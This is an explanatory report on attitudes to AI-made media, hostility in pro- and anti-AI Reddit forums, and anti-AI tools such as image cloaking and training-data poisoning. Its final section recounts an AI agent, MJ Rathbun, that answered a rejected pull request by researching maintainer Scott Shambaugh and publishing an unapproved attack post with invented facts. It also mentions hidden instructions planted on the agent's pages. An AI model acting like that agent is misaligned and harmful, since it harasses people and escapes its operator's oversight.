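The gap between people's comfort with human-made news and with AI-made news was widest in Denmark and the UK and narrower in Japan and Argentina. About a third of people in Japan and Argentina said they saw AI labels on news every day, compared with 6% in the UK. Seeing labels may make AI seem more normal, or publishers may use AI more openly where readers mind it less, but six countries are too few to tell which explanation is right.

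Attitudes have hardly changed as AI use has spread. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that in the six countries, the share of people using generative AI every week rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025 and 51% in 2026. Yet the 2026 survey, which added Australia, Finland and Norway, again found that 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, and 19% if humans provided some oversight. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) adds that discomfort was especially high for commentary and opinion. Because the countries changed, small differences between surveys are meaningless, but a large shift in opinion would probably have shown up.

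### Whether AI makes online life worse

The large surveys mostly cover AI in general, which includes medicine and jobs as well as fake videos. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults from 17 to 23 February 2026. Of these, 40% expected AI's impact on society over the next 20 years to be negative, 16% positive, and 31% equally positive and negative. Respondents were less pessimistic about its impact on them personally, which 31% expected to be negative and 23% positive.

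In its 2025 survey, the Reuters Institute asked people whether various organisations' use of generative AI would make their experience of dealing with them better or worse. More people expected it to improve their experience with search engines than to worsen it, but the reverse was true for news media, governments and especially politicians.

Social media may be where the dislike is strongest. Verasight's *Eight-in-ten Americans see AI on social media at least sometimes* reports that 80% of 1,000 American adults surveyed in May 2026 said they saw AI there at least sometimes. Half of the Korean social media users called AI content artificial or awkward, while 11.4% called it creative and 10.4% interesting.

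*Generative AI and News Report 2026* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2026) found that people who use AI heavily are more optimistic about it than people who never use it. Using AI may make people more optimistic, or people who already like the idea may be more likely to use it. Millions of people took up AI in those two years without becoming noticeably more comfortable with AI news, which counts somewhat against the first explanation.

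### The same text under different labels

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested whether an AI label makes an argument less persuasive. In July 2024 they recruited Americans online, and 1,601 of them passed an attention check. Each person rated their support for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then read an argument for the policy and rated their support again. GPT-4o wrote all four arguments, but a third of the participants were told that an expert AI model had written the one they read, a third were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label.

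Support rose by an average of 9.74 points. The rise was 0.11 points larger with the AI label than with no label (margin of error −1.73 to +1.96) and 1.04 points smaller than with the human label. Both differences could be due to chance. The labels also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the argument was or whether they intended to share it. Participants had noticed the AI label, since 94.6% of those who saw it believed it.

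Labels may still have some effect. The margin of error allows for an AI label removing up to 1.73 of the 9.74 points, or nearly a fifth of the argument's effect. The label used, "expert AI model", also sounds more authoritative than the small "AI-generated" tag on a TikTok video. In addition, 31% of the people who saw no label already assumed that AI had written the text, which left less for a label to change.

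The researchers deliberately picked policies that few people had strong views on, and GPT-4o wrote calm arguments full of evidence. A label might matter more on a first-person story, like those the covert accounts posted on r/changemyview, because much of the story's force comes from readers believing it happened to somebody.

Older participants responded about 3 points less well to the AI label than to the human one. This fits the Reuters Institute's finding that younger people are more comfortable with AI news. Together with Pew's results, these findings suggest that older people may be warier of AI when it informs or advises them, and younger people when it makes art. But age was one of five characteristics that Gallegos and colleagues tested, and the result only just reached statistical significance.

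In other experiments, AI labels lowered people's opinion of the material or its source. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of the research, describes one in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written. In another, people who learned that AI had written some advice rated its source as less competent, but they thought the advice was just as good and were just as willing to use it.

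These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments measured different things. Someone can call an argument unpersuasive after it has shifted their opinion by ten points, or think less of an adviser and still take the advice. Gallegos and colleagues measured the change in opinion, which is a better test of how a label affects propaganda. Ratings of the source are a better guide to whether readers will resent the person who posted the material.

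### Disliking AI material and upvoting it

Machine-written comments on Reddit mostly get similar votes to human ones, even though many people say they dislike AI material. The simplest explanation is that voters do not know which comments are machine-written. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, 39% of the participants who saw no label thought a human had written the AI's text, and most of the others who did not attribute it to AI were unsure.

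Readers' opinion of AI material also depends on which examples they recognise. Suppose someone reads 100 AI-written comments in a month and recognises only the 20 clumsiest. They will judge AI writing by those 20 and reasonably conclude that it is terrible. They take the other 80 for human comments and upvote the useful or funny ones. If AI writing improves, they will recognise fewer examples, but those will still be bad, so their opinion may not improve.

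Upvotes and surveys also measure different things. An upvote usually means that a reader found a comment helpful, amusing or agreeable, whereas survey answers show how people feel about where the material came from. The painting question in Pew's survey rests on the premise that a person can really like a picture before learning that AI made it. About half of the respondents said they would then like it less, but their first reaction would still have been sincere. For a song they liked, 58% of Americans said that learning AI had made it would change nothing. Forum votes also come only from the readers who choose to vote.

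People can use AI themselves and still dislike what others make with it. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 49% of adults used chatbots, and 24% used them to create or edit images or videos. Some of the 24% may be among the 40% who expect AI to harm society, but the published totals do not show how many, if any. For someone in both groups, making a birthday card with a chatbot is different from seeing a stranger's fake video in their feed.

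People are more clearly inconsistent about disclosure. Half of adults said they would publish work created mainly by AI without saying so, although they thought other people should disclose it (Cawley, 2026, *Half of adults admit they would publish work created mainly by AI*). Both answers make sense from an individual's point of view, because readers benefit from knowing, while writers who disclose AI use risk being trusted less.

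### Quality, deception, lost contact or lost work

Dislike of AI material could have several causes, and most surveys mix them together. Experiments with identical texts can rule out visible flaws as the cause of a worse rating under an AI label. Gallegos and colleagues cite an experiment by Altay and Gilardi in which people distrusted headlines labelled as AI-generated, even true or human-written ones, because they assumed AI had done all the work. This fits the Reuters Institute's finding that readers mind AI much less when a journalist stays in charge. A label on text that AI only lightly edited could therefore reduce trust in the writer more than the editing warrants.

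Quality still matters outside the laboratory, where AI material is often worse. The Korean survey allows a rough comparison of motives. More people chose "artificial or awkward" (49.9%) than doubted that the content was true (39.0%) or felt deceived when nobody disclosed the AI (33.8%). *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, an analysis of 516 posts and comments about slop from six subreddits, also found that users complained about defects, though some enjoyed the material. Users also objected to platforms' algorithms pushing it at them, a problem that better pictures would not fix.

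In Pew's imagined cases, people always found out afterwards that AI was involved, so the results don't distinguish dislike of AI from dislike of being misled. Researchers could test this by showing two groups the same painting. They would tell one group beforehand that AI had made it, and tell the other only after its members had said how much they liked it. If the second group ended up liking the painting less than the first, the late discovery would be the likely cause.

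Many people worry about losing human contact. Half of the Americans in Pew's June 2025 survey thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and only 5% thought it would make them better. When people who rated AI's risks to society as high explained why, they most often mentioned the weakening of human skills and connections. But the customer service case, in which people discover they have been talking to a machine, drew one of the mildest reactions of the seven. People may expect less human warmth from a complaints line than from a stranger who answers a post about their divorce. Pew did not ask about the second situation.

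There is least evidence on whether people object to AI-made material because it harms workers. Young adults' strong dislike of AI paintings and songs could reflect sympathy with artists, whose work AI companies have used for training and whose commissions they may be taking. It could equally reflect a belief that art should express what a person felt. An experiment could test this by showing people the same AI picture and telling half of them that the company had paid the artists whose work it trained on. If that half liked the picture more, at least part of the objection would be about how companies treat artists.

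## Forums for and against AI

Reddit's forums first divided over AI pictures. The image generators DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion came out between April and August 2022, months before ChatGPT, and art forums soon had to decide whether to accept images made with them. By that December, r/Art, the largest, had 22 million members and a "no AI art" rule. That month its moderators removed a digital illustration by Ben Moran and banned the artist. Moran told them that no AI was involved and offered to show the process. Judging by the title of Vice's *I Don't Believe You*, the moderators were not persuaded. The forum went into lockdown while the argument spread.

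### Art forums with and without a ban

*Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits* (Matatov, Aubin Le Quéré et al., 2024) measured how common such disputes were in 57 art subreddits up to the end of 2023. Of these, 24 prohibited AI images in their rules or descriptions, and 33 did not mention AI. The researchers searched image posts and their comments for 68 AI-related phrases, then used GPT-4o to classify the matches. They counted posts whose authors said the image was AI-made and posts that drew an accusation from someone else. In hand-checked samples, GPT-4o correctly classified about 93% of the post texts and 84% of other users' comments.

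Posts disclosed as AI-generated or accused of it made up only 0.49% of image posts in 2022 and 2023, in forums with and without bans alike. This figure leaves out AI images that nobody admitted to or noticed. Disclosed AI posts peaked in August 2022 and then declined in both kinds of forum, so bans can't be the main reason for the decline. Accusations rose sharply around the time of that peak and stayed fairly high for longer. Disclosures may have declined because the novelty wore off, or because people kept posting AI images but stopped saying so.

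The accusations also became harsher, especially in forums without a ban. Between early 2023 and the end of the year, the share of accusing comments with a negative tone rose from 39% to 42% in forums with a ban and from 28% to 51% in the others. Matatov and colleagues suggest that forums with a ban had better control of the problem. A ban also gives annoyed members a rule to cite, whereas members of other forums have to argue about whether AI images are acceptable. But the researchers classified forums by their current rules without knowing when those rules were adopted. Some forums classified as having a ban probably allowed AI images for part of the period, so the comparison is a weak test of what a ban does.

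Bans seem to have had a clearer effect on who stayed. Newcomers made about a quarter of the disclosed AI posts, but under 7% of all image posts. In forums without a rule, 17.8% of newcomers who started with an AI image posted again a month or more later, nearly the same as the 18.7% for newcomers in general. In forums with a ban, only 8.6% of those who started with an AI image did, compared with 23.5% of newcomers in general. Moderators may have removed some of these newcomers, and others may have left after a cold reception. The study did not track whether they joined a forum that welcomed AI.

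In *AI Rules?*, Lloyd and Naaman (2024) examined more than 300,000 subreddits and found that rules about AI were still uncommon, but that the number of subreddits with them had more than doubled in a year. The rules were most common in large subreddits and in those about art or celebrities. Moderators usually justified them by citing concerns about the quality or authenticity of posts.

Both allowing and banning AI content can cause problems for a forum. According to 404 Media's *Pissed Off Fans Flooded the Twin Peaks Reddit With AI Slop*, fans of the television series *Twin Peaks* flooded its subreddit with AI images to protest a policy that allowed them. Both sides claimed the support of the show's late co-creator, David Lynch, who had reportedly compared AI to a pencil. A ban can also exclude people it was not meant for. Zorz (2026) reports in *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs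 go down with them* that when r/opensource, a forum for freely shared software, barred AI projects in October 2026, it added rules that also shut out programmers who work alone and people who don't speak English.

Most discussion of AI among artists is calmer than this. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 122,000 conversations from 80 creative subreddits, including some devoted to AI tools. People mainly talked about how to use the tools, and discussed ethics in bursts around major events.

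### What each side says it is defending

Some subreddits are devoted entirely to the dispute over AI. r/aiwars invites supporters and opponents to argue with each other. r/DefendingAIArt is for supporters and bans debate. Opponents have r/antiai, r/ArtistHate (despite its name) and r/clankers, which is named after a mock slur for robots.

Supporters say that AI lets people create the pictures they imagine without spending years learning to draw. Opponents call this theft from the artists whose work the models learned from. The reply in a post pinned to the top of r/DefendingAIArt is that training a model "is like looking at someone's finished work and learning", according to QOSHE's *Inside the heated subreddit where AI-generated art is celebrated over 'pencil slop'* (2026), a repost of a Fast Company article. Members also want to discuss their hobby without ridicule, though they often ridicule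 their opponents. Some of their favourite posts show someone tricking an opponent into calling a human drawing AI-made.

Opponents say they are defending artists' income, their right to refuse, and a kind of expression they think a machine cannot provide. Users quoted in *Defective, Amplified, Contested* feared that slop would cost people their jobs and crowd out genuine creators. Some evidence of crowding comes from Pixiv, a Japanese art site that requires AI labels. A study by Wei and Tyson, described by Matatov and colleagues, found that the arrival of AI brought 50% more new artworks there but no matching rise in views or comments. The number of new artists working without AI fell by 4.3%.

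The two sides' main arguments often address different questions. Even if training a model is no worse than studying a painting, an illustrator can still lose commissions to the model. And the illustrator's loss doesn't show that someone who uses AI to make a picture of their own dog has done anything wrong. Consent is the hardest question to settle, because supporters think looking at public work never needed permission, while opponents think copying millions of works into a training set does.

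The dispute has spread beyond art. r/cogsuckers takes its name from an insult for people attached to chatbots. In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a subreddit for people with AI companions, one member complains that harassment is making people leave that group and similar ones.

### Measuring hostility in 25 forums

The most detailed evidence on these forums comes from *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), for which Zhang, Jiang and colleagues collected 931,640 posts made between ChatGPT's release and June 2026. They started with 74 candidate subreddits and read each one's name, description and up to 20 of its posts. They counted a forum as part of the dispute if its name or description showed that it was for supporting, opposing or debating AI. If that was unclear, at least 11 of the 20 posts had to be about the dispute. This left 15 anti-AI forums, four pro-AI forums and two mixed ones,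 including r/aiwars. For comparison, they added four large forums about AI in general, such as r/ChatGPT.

The researchers called a post toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it would probably make someone leave a discussion. Strong criticism of a model or company did not count unless it was insulting. They also labeled each toxic post with one main target: AI systems and their output, AI companies, supporters of AI, opponents of AI, platforms and other institutions, or anything else.

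Three researchers labelled 766 posts by hand and used them to test eight language models. The best, GPT-5.4-mini, caught 79% of the toxic posts, and 73% of the posts it flagged were toxic. It then labelled the whole collection:

| Type of forum | Posts labelled | Toxic | Main target of the toxic posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI | 14,433 | 35.6% | Opponents of AI (67.2%) |
| Anti-AI | 41,447 | 29.1% | Supporters of AI (46.5%) |
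| Mixed | 8,896 | 24.7% | Both sides (about 40% each) |
| General | 270,869 | 4.4% | AI systems and companies (67.5%) |

Overall, the model classified 30.0% of posts in the dispute forums as toxic, nearly seven times the rate in the general forums. The model's mistakes do not explain this gap. In the hand-labelled sample from the dispute forums, it missed 22 toxic posts and wrongly flagged 25 others, so its errors nearly cancelled out. The human labels alone give rates of about 27% in the dispute forums and 2% in the general ones, an even larger ratio.

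Part of the gap must come from differences in subject, though, because someone asking r/ChatGPT how to format a spreadsheet has little reason to insult anybody. A fairer comparison would include only general-forum posts about whether AI art is theft, but Zhang and colleagues did not make that comparison.

The table also doesn't show that supporters of AI are ruder than opponents. r/DefendingAIArt supplied 94% of the pro-AI posts, and 37.2% of its posts were toxic, compared with 9.8% in the other three pro-AI forums combined. Toxicity also varies widely among the anti-AI forums. When the researchers gave each forum equal weight, they found no significant difference between the sides.

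The study also leaves out a lot of what people see in these forums. It labelled only posts with at least five words of text below the title, and almost half of the posts collected from the dispute forums had none. Many of those were presumably pictures and memes. The study didn't label comments for toxicity either, so it can't show how often a post led to a flame war.

The comments in r/DefendingAIArt are free of argument, according to QOSHE. A ban on debate stops the two sides from fighting there, but members can still insult absent opponents. In r/aiwars, opponents are present and can reply. The two mixed forums had the lowest toxicity of the three dispute groups, but with so few forums, the difference could be due to chance.

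### Attacks on machines, companies and people

Multiplying the rates in the table by the target shares gives a better estimate of how much abuse is about people. About 24% of all posts in the pro-AI forums were toxic attacks on opponents of AI, and about 14% of all posts in the anti-AI forums were toxic attacks on supporters. In the general forums, only about 1.4% of posts were toxic and about something other than AI systems or companies.

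Some of this abuse is severe. In one example from the researchers' labelling guide, paraphrased to protect its author, someone wishes death on people who promote AI. In another, someone calls opponents of AI hypocrites and pathetic frauds.

The figure for the anti-AI forums depends heavily on three of the largest, r/antiai, r/ArtistHate and r/Ai_art_is_not_art, where between 46% and 60% of toxic posts attacked supporters of AI. Toxic posts in several smaller forums mostly attacked the technology. In r/clankers, 84.1% of toxic posts were aimed at AI systems. If 30% of the forum's posts were toxic, which is the average for the dispute forums, fewer than 5% of all its posts would be attacks on anything else. A high toxicity score is therefore a poor measure of how much a forum's members abuse other people.

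But an attack on an AI system can still hurt a person. The "AI systems" label includes attacks on what the systems produce, such as a post that calls an AI-made video revolting garbage. The person who made the video may well take that personally, especially if they spent hours on it.

Attacks on companies are also hard to separate from attacks on people. One user quoted in *Defective, Amplified, Contested* wrote "Mark Zuckerberg is AI slop" after Zuckerberg liked an AI-made picture on Facebook. The remark insults Zuckerberg, complains about his company's product and comments on the picture, so a labeller who can choose only one target has to ignore the other two. When Zhang and colleagues relabelled the posts in their "other or multiple" category and allowed several targets, no category's share changed by more than 1.1 percentage points. They did not relabel posts that already had a single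 target.

### More posts, but not much more hostility

The dispute forums grew from 124 usable posts in January 2023 to 4,712 in January 2026. r/antiai, the largest of those against AI, was founded in March 2025 and received 47,035 posts in its first 15 months.

Toxicity rose much less, from 24.3% in 2023 to 30.3% in 2024, and then stayed between about 27% and 35% every month. Major AI events brought in many more posts but hardly changed how toxic they were. In March 2025, OpenAI released an image generator that people used to imitate the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, and posts in the dispute forums rose by 141%. Their toxicity stayed between 28.4% and 32.1% from February to April.

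### Action outside the forums

Zhang and colleagues also looked for posts about concrete steps against AI. They searched for 46 known tools and actions, then used GPT-5.4-mini to discard passing mentions, which left 3,312 posts. They call these posts "actions", but most of those about cloaking, poisoning and trapping crawlers only discuss the tools.

About half of the 3,312 posts came from the general forums and were mostly about detecting AI-written text, often in schoolwork. In the dispute forums, the most common subject was image cloaking. Tools such as Glaze and Nightshade make small changes to a picture so that a model trained on it learns the wrong thing. Earlier research suggests that this protection weakens once model trainers adapt to it. The two sides have some common ground on cloaking. In the 14 critical posts in pro-AI forums, supporters of AI mostly doubted that it worked or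 mocked its users, and none objected in principle to artists using it.

Only 4.6% of the posts were about data poisoning, which means planting bad material for AI companies to collect. Website owners can use the best-known tool, Poison Fountain, to send AI companies' crawlers (the programs that gather web pages) to a feed of text and code with deliberate errors. The researchers checked samples of the code by hand and found defects in two-thirds of them, yet 93.6% of the tool's code passed a public filter for training data, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code.

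Some of this material has reached places where AI companies might find it. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, stored 564 different documents from three such traps in the first half of 2026. The researchers also searched 443 million documents and found one page from another tool, Nepenthes, in a published training set. They did not train a model on any of this material, so its effect on AI systems is unknown, though one page in 443 million is unlikely to have mattered.

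The campaign also depends on very few people. Poison Fountain's developer wrote more than half of the posts in the subreddit devoted to it.

Some members of each side act against the other. In pro-AI forums, people proposed reporting opponents to Reddit's administrators and organising votes. In anti-AI forums, they described reporting AI images as spam, or reposting AI videos elsewhere to trigger copyright checks. The study found only ten such posts, five from each side. This count is a poor measure of how common harassment is, because the search relied mainly on the names of tools, and people can send abuse without using a named tool.

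### Do the forums make people hostile?

A forum may be hostile because it attracts people who are already hostile, because its members write more rudely there than elsewhere, or because taking part gradually makes them angrier. Only the last is radicalisation, and the existing evidence, though indirect, points more towards the first two.

If the extra posts in March 2025 had been as mild as those in the general forums, the toxicity rate should have fallen by about half, to around 15%. It did not fall, so the people who wrote them were already about as hostile as the usual members. If they were newcomers, they had no time to become radicalised. But the study doesn't separate newcomers from existing members, who may have posted more that month.

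Zhang and colleagues also give figures for individual authors across all 25 forums. Of those who posted once, 7.6% wrote something toxic. Of those who posted 21 to 100 times, 64.3% did so at least once. People who post more have more chances to be rude, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean that people get angrier the longer they stay. If every post had the same 7.6% chance of being toxic, about 81% of people with 21 posts would have written at least one toxic post, and the share would be higher for people with more. The real figure is lower, so radicalisation isn't needed to explain it. Radicalisation is still possible, because the figures mix very different forums and don't show whether an author's toxic posts came early or late.

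There is also little sign that angry talk leads people to act against AI. Forums that directed more of their toxicity at AI's supporters discussed cloaking, poisoning and crawler traps more often. But after the researchers adjusted for how often people posted and how toxic their forums were, those who had posted about an action had about 30% lower odds of having posted something toxic than other people did. Without that adjustment, 27.4% of them had posted something toxic, compared with 11.4% of all posters. Among people who had done both, the toxic post came first about as often as chance would predict.

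Forums also sort people by opinion, so a change in membership is easily mistaken for people changing their minds. Bans on AI images seem to discourage people who make them from staying in art forums. Some forums about the AI dispute go further and exclude people for being on the other side. In 2023, the moderators of one anti-AI subreddit announced that they were banning supporters of AI by hand because the bots that usually did it were down. In 2026, someone in a pro-AI subreddit asked why it had no bot to ban opponents.

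People may also adapt to a forum's manners as soon as they arrive. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Rajadesingan, Resnick and Budak found that political subreddits keep distinctive levels of toxicity, and attributed this to people quickly learning how to behave in each community. If the same applies here, someone could be abusive in r/antiai and pleasant in a gardening forum.

Tracking the same people over time could separate these explanations. Researchers could take everyone who began posting in r/antiai in a given month and score everything they wrote on Reddit for rudeness in the year before and the year after. If they had been just as rude about AI's supporters beforehand, the forum mostly attracted people who already behaved that way. If they became ruder with their first post there, but not in other subreddits, they were adapting to the forum's norms. A slow rise over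 many months that also appeared in unrelated subreddits would be good evidence that the forum had changed them.

A study of whether joining a forum makes people more hostile would need a comparison group of people who argued about AI but never joined, because the same event can make someone both join and become angrier. An illustrator who has just lost a client to an image generator might have grown more hostile even without joining r/antiai. People may also join at their angriest and then calm down, which would hide any effect the forum had.

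It would also have to track people who leave. Suppose a forum has 40 members who post equally often. Ten of them are rude in half of their posts, and the other 30 never are, so 12.5% of all posts are rude. If 20 of the polite members get tired of the rudeness and leave, the share of rude posts doubles to 25%, although nobody who stayed has become ruder.

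## An AI agent's attack on a software volunteer

In February 2026, an AI agent going by the name MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a software volunteer who had turned down its code. An AI agent is a system that acts over many steps without a person approving each one.

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) says people download it about 130 million times a month. Outsiders propose changes to the code through "pull requests" on GitHub, and maintainers like Shambaugh decide whether to accept them. AI tools had led to so many poor requests that the project now required a human who could show they understood any new code.

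### The rejected code and the post

The agent had picked a small task labelled "Good first issue". It replaced one function with a faster one in three places and measured a 36% drop in running time, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. A program would have to perform the operation about 134,000 times to save one second. Shambaugh had found this improvement himself, and writing up the task took him longer than making the change would have. He explained in a follow-up post that the project reserves such tasks so that beginners can learn to contribute. On 11 February he closed the request, saying that the task was for human contributors.

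The agent looked up Shambaugh's past work and published a post of about 1,100 words called "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) reports that the agent accused him in the post of insecurity and of guarding his little territory. The agent then linked to the post under the closed request, adding "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

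The post's main charge was hypocrisy, because the project had accepted a 25% speed-up from Shambaugh and refused the agent's 36% speed-up. The speed-ups were for different pieces of code, so the larger one was not necessarily the better contribution. Shambaugh says the post also contained invented facts.

The agent also published a log of the episode, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), in which it files the post under "Counterattack" and lists "Fight back" among the lessons learned. The agent planned to watch for Shambaugh's response, perhaps appeal to other maintainers, and record future incidents to build a case for "AI contributor rights".

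Shambaugh replied calmly on the closed request, explaining the rule and saying that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for its conduct. He held off on the ban that such an attack would normally bring. The agent's apology is dated the same day as the attack. In the copy kept as Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* (2026), the agent admits that it "crossed a line" and should have asked for clarification. But the original attack stayed online, and the agent kept sending code to other projects.

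### The operator's set-up

The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. In an account that Shambaugh published, the operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program released a few weeks earlier that lets people run agents on their own computers with internet access. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

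The operator had told the agent to schedule its own recurring tasks, such as checking GitHub for replies, finding projects and submitting code. The agent also had to blog often about its work, which saved the operator from reading progress messages. The operator's messages were mostly five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the matplotlib post drew complaints, the operator wrote "you should act more professional".

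OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a text file called SOUL.md, which the agent reads at the start of each session and may edit. Rathbun's file began by telling the agent that it was important and a "scientific programming God". It told the agent to have strong opinions, call things out and champion free speech. Under the heading "Don't stand down", it said not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate you". The file also recommended charm over cruelty, and its one firm rule began "Don't be an asshole".

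None of this tells the agent to attack anyone, but it could lead to an attack. A scheduled task prompts the agent to check for replies, and the model receives Shambaugh's message along with the personality file. It then has to produce what the character in the file would do next. That character is a brilliant programmer who never backs down, and Shambaugh has told it that its code is unwelcome because it is a machine. Models learn from internet text full of angry complaints about gatekeepers, so this one has plenty of examples to follow.

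The file also includes an instruction to be resourceful, which makes looking into the reviewer's history a natural step. The agent has standing instructions to blog about its dealings on GitHub, so it responds with a public post, which nobody has to approve. The rule against being an asshole is too vague to prevent this. In its log, the agent described the attack as refusing to accept discrimination quietly, and a character can do that while believing it is behaving well.

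This is a reconstruction that nobody seems to have tested. Researchers could give a model the same file and the same rejection a few hundred times, count the personal attacks, and repeat the test without the "Don't stand down" lines. They would have to guess which model to use, since it isn't clear which of the operator's models wrote the post.

### Who decided to attack

After reading the operator's account, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. These are his own judgements, and he did not calculate them from data.

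The best evidence against a human impostor is the agent's activity on GitHub. Shambaugh found that the account had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the attack eight hours into that period. Manita and Amari date the code request to Monday 9 February, but Shambaugh places it within the 59 hours. The agent also researched and wrote long posts faster than a person could have by hand. Its posts were full of the usual signs of AI writing, while the operator's statement rambled and had spelling mistakes. The evidence for an impostor is that no such attack had happened before, and that a study from Tsinghua University estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

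Shambaugh also treats the 59 hours as good evidence that the agent acted on its own, which is less convincing. The agent would also have worked through the night if its operator had ordered the attack in a single message. The agent's speed and writing style don't distinguish between these two explanations either.

The case that the agent acted without direction therefore depends on weaker evidence. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which a troll would have had little reason to arrange. It mentioned corrective guidance in its GitHub comments only after the incident. The operator denied directing the attack or reading the post beforehand, although the statement also contains the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The operator probably left out a "not", since the sentence comes between two denials.

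However, the operator may have directed the attack. The operator is anonymous, could have invented the personality file, and could send the agent messages throughout the 59 hours. Someone created a cryptocurrency named after Rathbun an hour or two after the story became popular on Hacker News, which suggests a possible motive for staging the quarrel, though Shambaugh thinks unconnected opportunists were more likely behind it. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a post that borrows Shambaugh's title, thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this unaided but that prompting one to do it would be trivial. A reader commenting under Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. Undirected action still seems the most likely explanation, but odds of nearly four to one over a directed attack seem slightly too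 high.

Complete activity logs would settle most of this. The public record covers only what the agent did on GitHub, while a full log would show every message from the operator between the rejection and the attack, and whether a scheduled check for replies had set off the research. Old versions of SOUL.md would show who wrote "Don't stand down". The operator claims not to know when that line appeared, and the agent may have added it. The misspelled "Your a scientific programming God!" looks like a human wrote it. An operator could forge a log, so records from the companies that supplied the models would be better evidence. However, investigators would need them from several companies.

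Shambaugh argues that whether a person ordered the attack matters less than people think, because easy and untraceable harassment is now possible either way. One of his readers disagreed, writing that people who build AI tools benefit when deliberate abuse is mistaken for a machine error. The reader has a point, because the two cases need different remedies even though the harm to Shambaugh was the same. Punishing people who order attacks would not stop agents that attack without orders. Preventing those attacks requires limits on what an unattended agent can publish.

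### Whether the author of code should matter

Shambaugh estimates, without a systematic count, that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent. These appeared mostly where people had linked directly to the agent's post. Many of these commenters asked why he hadn't accepted the code if it was good.

Judging code without regard to its author would protect newcomers from prejudice, and software runs the same whoever wrote it. But reviewing a change takes a volunteer's time, and part of the benefit is that the contributor learns something and comes back. Some projects also expect contributors to take responsibility for their work. LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building programming languages, requires them to be able to answer questions about it during review.

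In later discussion, the maintainers decided that the speed-up was too fragile and machine-dependent, so they would not have merged it anyway. One reader said that Shambaugh could have avoided the drama by giving that reason first. Another replied that a human would at least have learned from the feedback. Rejecting the code on its merits might have given the agent less to complain about, but the maintainers had not yet reached that view, and the task was reserved for beginners.

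Other maintainers' decisions give the agent's argument more support. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) examined 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop. In 117 cases the maintainer's only stated reason was that the code looked AI-generated, and in 439 the maintainer gave no reason. A human programmer whose code resembles a chatbot's could get the same treatment.

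### False quotations and suspected bots

On Friday 13 February, the technology news site Ars Technica published an article about the attack that included quotations attributed to Shambaugh's blog that he had never written. The site withdrew the article later that day, and its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, apologised for what he called "a serious failure of our standards". According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the reporter Benj Edwards took the blame, saying he had been ill and rushing and had accidentally used ChatGPT's paraphrase as a direct quotation. Some readers took the retraction to mean that the attack had never happened.

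Shambaugh's readers soon began to doubt each other. Under his second post, an agent that openly identified itself left a long comment on how the fabrications had accumulated. Someone replied that nobody was reading "this AI generated slop comment", but another reader said they had read it and found it useful. Under his fourth post, a reader complained that AI agents were advertising their software in the comments. A commenter who had advertised their software said there was no proof they were a bot and accused the reader of defamation. They conceded that AI had generated the text but said a human was behind it. A third person said it was "painfully obvious" that AI had written it.

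Matt notes in *Misaligned PRs* that people used to worry about bots pretending to be human, and now some also worry about humans pretending to be bots.

### Compared with a human flame war

Shambaugh stayed polite and the agent apologised, so their exchange never really became a flame war. The spectators were angrier, and one reader reported that many people had filled the agent's GitHub pages with hidden instructions for it and a string of characters that makes Anthropic's Claude models stop responding.

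The attack took the operator almost no effort, while Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a response. A person with a grudge can also write 1,100 words, but most would need an evening to research a stranger's career and might reconsider. By the agent's own account, it was in a public battle only two hours after submitting the code.

The agent could also keep going without sleep, but its hostility was brief. According to its personality file, it starts each session "fresh" and relies on its files for memory, so it would keep a grudge between sessions only if it had written it down. A human opponent might have stayed angry for weeks. The post could last much longer, and an employer's chatbot might one day find it and repeat the accusations.

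The largest difference is accountability. Shambaugh contrasts the agent with Ars Technica, where more than 1,300 commenters knew whom to blame for the false quotations. Anonymous people also attack others online and escape the consequences, but in those cases a person decided to attack. Rathbun also sent code to SymPy, a mathematics library. On SymPy's mailing list, a contributor pointed out that the project's AI policy assumed a human would be responsible. Manita, who co-wrote the policy study, proposed an amendment. SymPy closed the amendment without adopting it, and the wider issue was still open in May 2026.

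### Later cases in 2026

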